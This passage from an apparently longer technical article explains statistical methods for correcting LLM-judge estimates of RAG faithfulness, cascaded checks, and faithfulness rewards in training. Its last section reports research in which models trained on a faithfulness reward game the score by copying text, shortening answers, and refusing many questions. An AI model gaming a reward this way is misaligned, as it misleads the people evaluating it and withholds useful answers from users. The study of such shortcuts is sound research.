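Human labels can correct the judge's average without anyone having to label every answer. *Prediction-powered inference* starts with the judge's average on a large set of answers, then subtracts the judge's average error on a small, randomly chosen set that people have also labelled. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the estimator for yes-or-no labels:

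estimate = (1/*n*) Σᵢ *Ŷ*ᵢ − (1/*m*) Σⱼ (*Ŷ*ⱼ − *Y*ⱼ)

Here *Ŷ* is the judge's label and *Y* is the human label, where 1 means faithful and 0 means unfaithful. The first sum covers the *n* answers that only the judge has labelled, and the second covers the *m* answers with both labels.

Suppose a judge finds 86% of 10,000 answers faithful. On another 200 answers, it passes 170 and people pass 160, so it overstates the pass rate by 5 percentage points. Subtracting this from 86% gives a corrected estimate of 81%. If the judge and people disagree on 14 of the 200 answers (12 that the judge wrongly passes and two that it wrongly fails), the 95% margin of error is 3.7 points. The 200 human labels alone would give an estimate of 80% with a margin of 5.5 points, and reducing that margin to 3.7 points would take about 460 human labels.

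The correction applies to the average, so an operator can't use it to find and block the unfaithful answers among the 10,000. The labelled answers must also be a random sample from the system under test. If people label only the answers that look suspicious, the correction will be wrong.

*ARES* (Saad-Falcon, Potts and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to RAG evaluation. A language model first writes questions and answers about the operator's documents, including deliberately bad answers. ARES uses these to train three small classifiers, one each for faithfulness, passage relevance and answer relevance. It then scores a system with the classifiers and corrects the average scores using human labels. It needed at least about 150 human labels to work, and replacing them with GPT-4 labels made the results worse.

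The test of faithfulness used two datasets with 200 human labels for each.

| Dataset | ARES estimate of faithful answers | True share | Classifier's accuracy on single answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 47.8% | 45.8% | 62.5% |
| CNN/Daily Mail | 83.5% | 85.9% | 84.0% |

The estimates are close even though the classifier was wrong on more than a third of the Wizard of Wikipedia answers. But the table doesn't show how much the classifier contributed, because the 200 human labels alone could easily have given estimates this close. Without the classifier, their standard error is about 3.5 points on that dataset and 2.5 on the other. The classifiers also transferred poorly to other languages and to code, where Kendall's tau for ranking systems was about 0.3.

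Later work shows when a judge is worth including. Chen, Lu and colleagues analyse a tuned version of the estimator, called PPI++, which gives the judge a weight λ:

estimate = human average + λ × (judge's average on unlabelled answers − judge's average on labelled answers)

A λ of 1 gives the original estimator, and a λ of 0 ignores the judge. For yes-or-no labels, the best choice of λ provably minimizes the variance in large samples.

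Their formulas show that a judge is less useful here too when errors are rare. With a recall of 0.86, a false-alarm rate of 0.20 and 5% of answers unfaithful, the original estimator has more than three times the variance of the human labels alone, even with unlimited unlabelled answers. The best λ, about 0.18, reduces the variance by only 12% relative to human labels alone. If 30% of answers are unfaithful, the best λ is about 0.58 and reduces it by 38%.

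An older correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, calculates the error rate directly from the share of answers flagged:

π = (share flagged − *f*) / (*R* − *f*)

A flag rate of 23.3% gives an estimated share of unfaithful answers of (0.233 − 0.20)/0.66 = 5%. If the true false-alarm rate is 0.22 but the operator assumes 0.20, the estimate for the same system rises to 7.9%. Chen, Lu and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than this method in large samples.

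Most versions of prediction-powered inference assume that the choice of what to label doesn't depend on earlier results. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) relaxes this assumption for ranking LLMs, so evaluators can use earlier comparisons to choose the next one.

### Checks in series

An operator can run a cheap check on every answer and a more expensive one only on the answers it flags. Suppose a small verifier with a recall of 0.95 and a false-alarm rate of 0.40 sends its flagged answers to a judge with a recall of 0.86 and a false-alarm rate of 0.20. If the two make independent mistakes, the combined recall is 0.95 × 0.86 = 0.82 and the combined false-alarm rate is 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.08. If 5% of answers are unfaithful, 35% of the final flags are right, compared with 18% for the judge alone, and the judge has to check only 43% of the answers.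 In practice, both checks will often make mistakes on the same answers, so the improvement would be smaller. The judge also can't catch errors that the verifier didn't flag.

Small verifiers suit the first stage because they can process long evidence with little compute. In *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026), a language model extracts claims from the short answer alone, and an encoder about 5% of that model's size (435 million parameters) compares the claims with the source.

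*The Surprising Universality of LLM Outputs* (2026) proposes a first stage that needs even less computation, comparing the words of an answer with a reference table. It is roughly 100,000 times faster than sampling methods, based on estimates of their running time, but its AUC is 0.15 lower. It also detects reasoning errors poorly, so a system that relied on it to select doubtful cases would let many of these errors through.

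Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Verify when Uncertain*, put a sampling check first. If a model's ten answers agree closely, the system accepts the answer, and if they disagree strongly, the system flags it. For scores in between, a second model answers the question too, and the system compares the two models' answers. The added cost, relative to sampling alone, is roughly

share of questions sent on × size of second model / size of first model

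With a 7B model and a 70B checker, checking every question adds ten times the compute used for sampling, while checking 40% of questions adds four times.

The measured reduction in checking was modest. With Llama-3-70B as the checker, keeping 95% of the improvement in AUROC required sending it 72% to 86.5% of questions, depending on the dataset. Keeping 70% of the improvement required sending 39.5% to 48.5%. Errors that the model repeats the most consistently across samples never reach the checker. The thresholds carried over to new questions from the same dataset with only a small loss.

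Cherif's system chooses a detector for each input. It cut costs by a factor of about 1.7 with little loss of quality, though only on small models.

The order of the checks can matter more than which checks the system includes. Kim and colleagues tried three ways of combining GPT-5.1 with bibtex-updater, a rule-based tool that looks up references in databases.

| Arrangement | Bad references flagged | Valid references flagged |
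|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 alone | 83.7% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.1 decides when to call the tool | 98.0% | 47.0% |
| GPT-5.1 always sees the tool's result | 84.3% | 14.4% |
| Tool first, then GPT-5.1 for unresolved references | 97.4% | 3.9% |

When the model could search databases itself, it tended to flag a reference as soon as one search found no match. In the last arrangement, the model could not overrule the tool on clear cases. The researchers treat the last row as an upper bound because they built the tool alongside the benchmark. Claims in ordinary text would probably be harder to check, since they have no database record to match.

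### Training a model to raise its score

A faithfulness score can also serve as a reward in training. Zhou and colleagues trained search agents, models that search repeatedly while they reason, and rewarded them for using the retrieved text and for basing their answers on their reasoning. Use of the retrieved text improved by about 14%, and support for the answer by about 7.7%, compared with a similar agent rewarded only for correct answers. Accuracy also rose. The study used the same faithfulness measures for training and evaluation, so some of the gain in faithfulness could come from the model learning to satisfy those measures.

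Rewarding only correct final answers can make grounding worse. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) found that this practice increased unfaithful reasoning in small models, even when their answers were right, and that rewarding individual steps reduced it.

A reward based only on faithfulness has a different problem, because a model can raise its score without grounding its own statements any better. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, trained Qwen3.5-9B to maximize the share of sentences that a verifier found supported. They used GRPO, which samples several answers to a question and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. They also tried adding a penalty for drifting from the original model or one for copying. The table shows the results on ASQA, a set of questions that need long answers. "Empty" sentences are those that the verifier accepts from the question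 alone, such as "The song was released."

| Training | Faithfulness score | Text copied | Words per answer | Empty sentences | Refusals | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 73.5 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Faithfulness reward | 98.9% | 72.8% | 13.7 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| With drift penalty | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60.0 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| With copying penalty | 92.0% | 11.8% | 36.9 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |

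The faithfulness reward alone produced an almost perfect score, but the answers were less than a fifth as long and matched the reference answers much less often. Each penalty prevented one shortcut and encouraged others. With the copying penalty, for example, the model refused to answer nearly two thirds of the questions.

Copying pays because a copied sentence almost always has support. If ρ is the share of copied sentences, and *s*_c and *s*_a are the shares of copied and original sentences that the passages support, the score is

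*F* = *s*_a + ρ(*s*_c − *s*_a)

According to the human labels in RAGTruth, 1.9% of copied sentences and 12.2% of original ones are unsupported. At those rates, a model that switched from writing every sentence itself to copying every sentence would raise its score from 0.878 to 0.981, although it would be no better at writing supported sentences of its own.

Pham and colleagues' alternative, Authored-Sentence Credit, rewards a sentence only if it is mostly original, adds something to the question and is supported by the passages. It also compares sentences with one another, so a copied sentence gets no credit for being in a good answer. Across 20 combinations of models and datasets, the method reduced the error rate of original sentences by a median of 38% and increased supported original sentences by a median of 46%. Human annotators found 33.2% of Llama-3.1-8B's sentences unsupported before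 this training and 24.8% after. Two LLM judges rated the trained model's answers about as good overall as the original model's.

A developer who chooses prompts by their faithfulness score probably encourages the same shortcuts, though more weakly. Tracking answer length, refusals, copied text and correctness alongside the score would reveal these shortcuts. Copying isn't always a fault, since some users want exact quotations, and Pham and colleagues note that an ordinary faithfulness reward already produces them. Their own method, by contrast, rewards supported sentences but not refusals, so the trained models refused less often when the passages didn't contain the answer.
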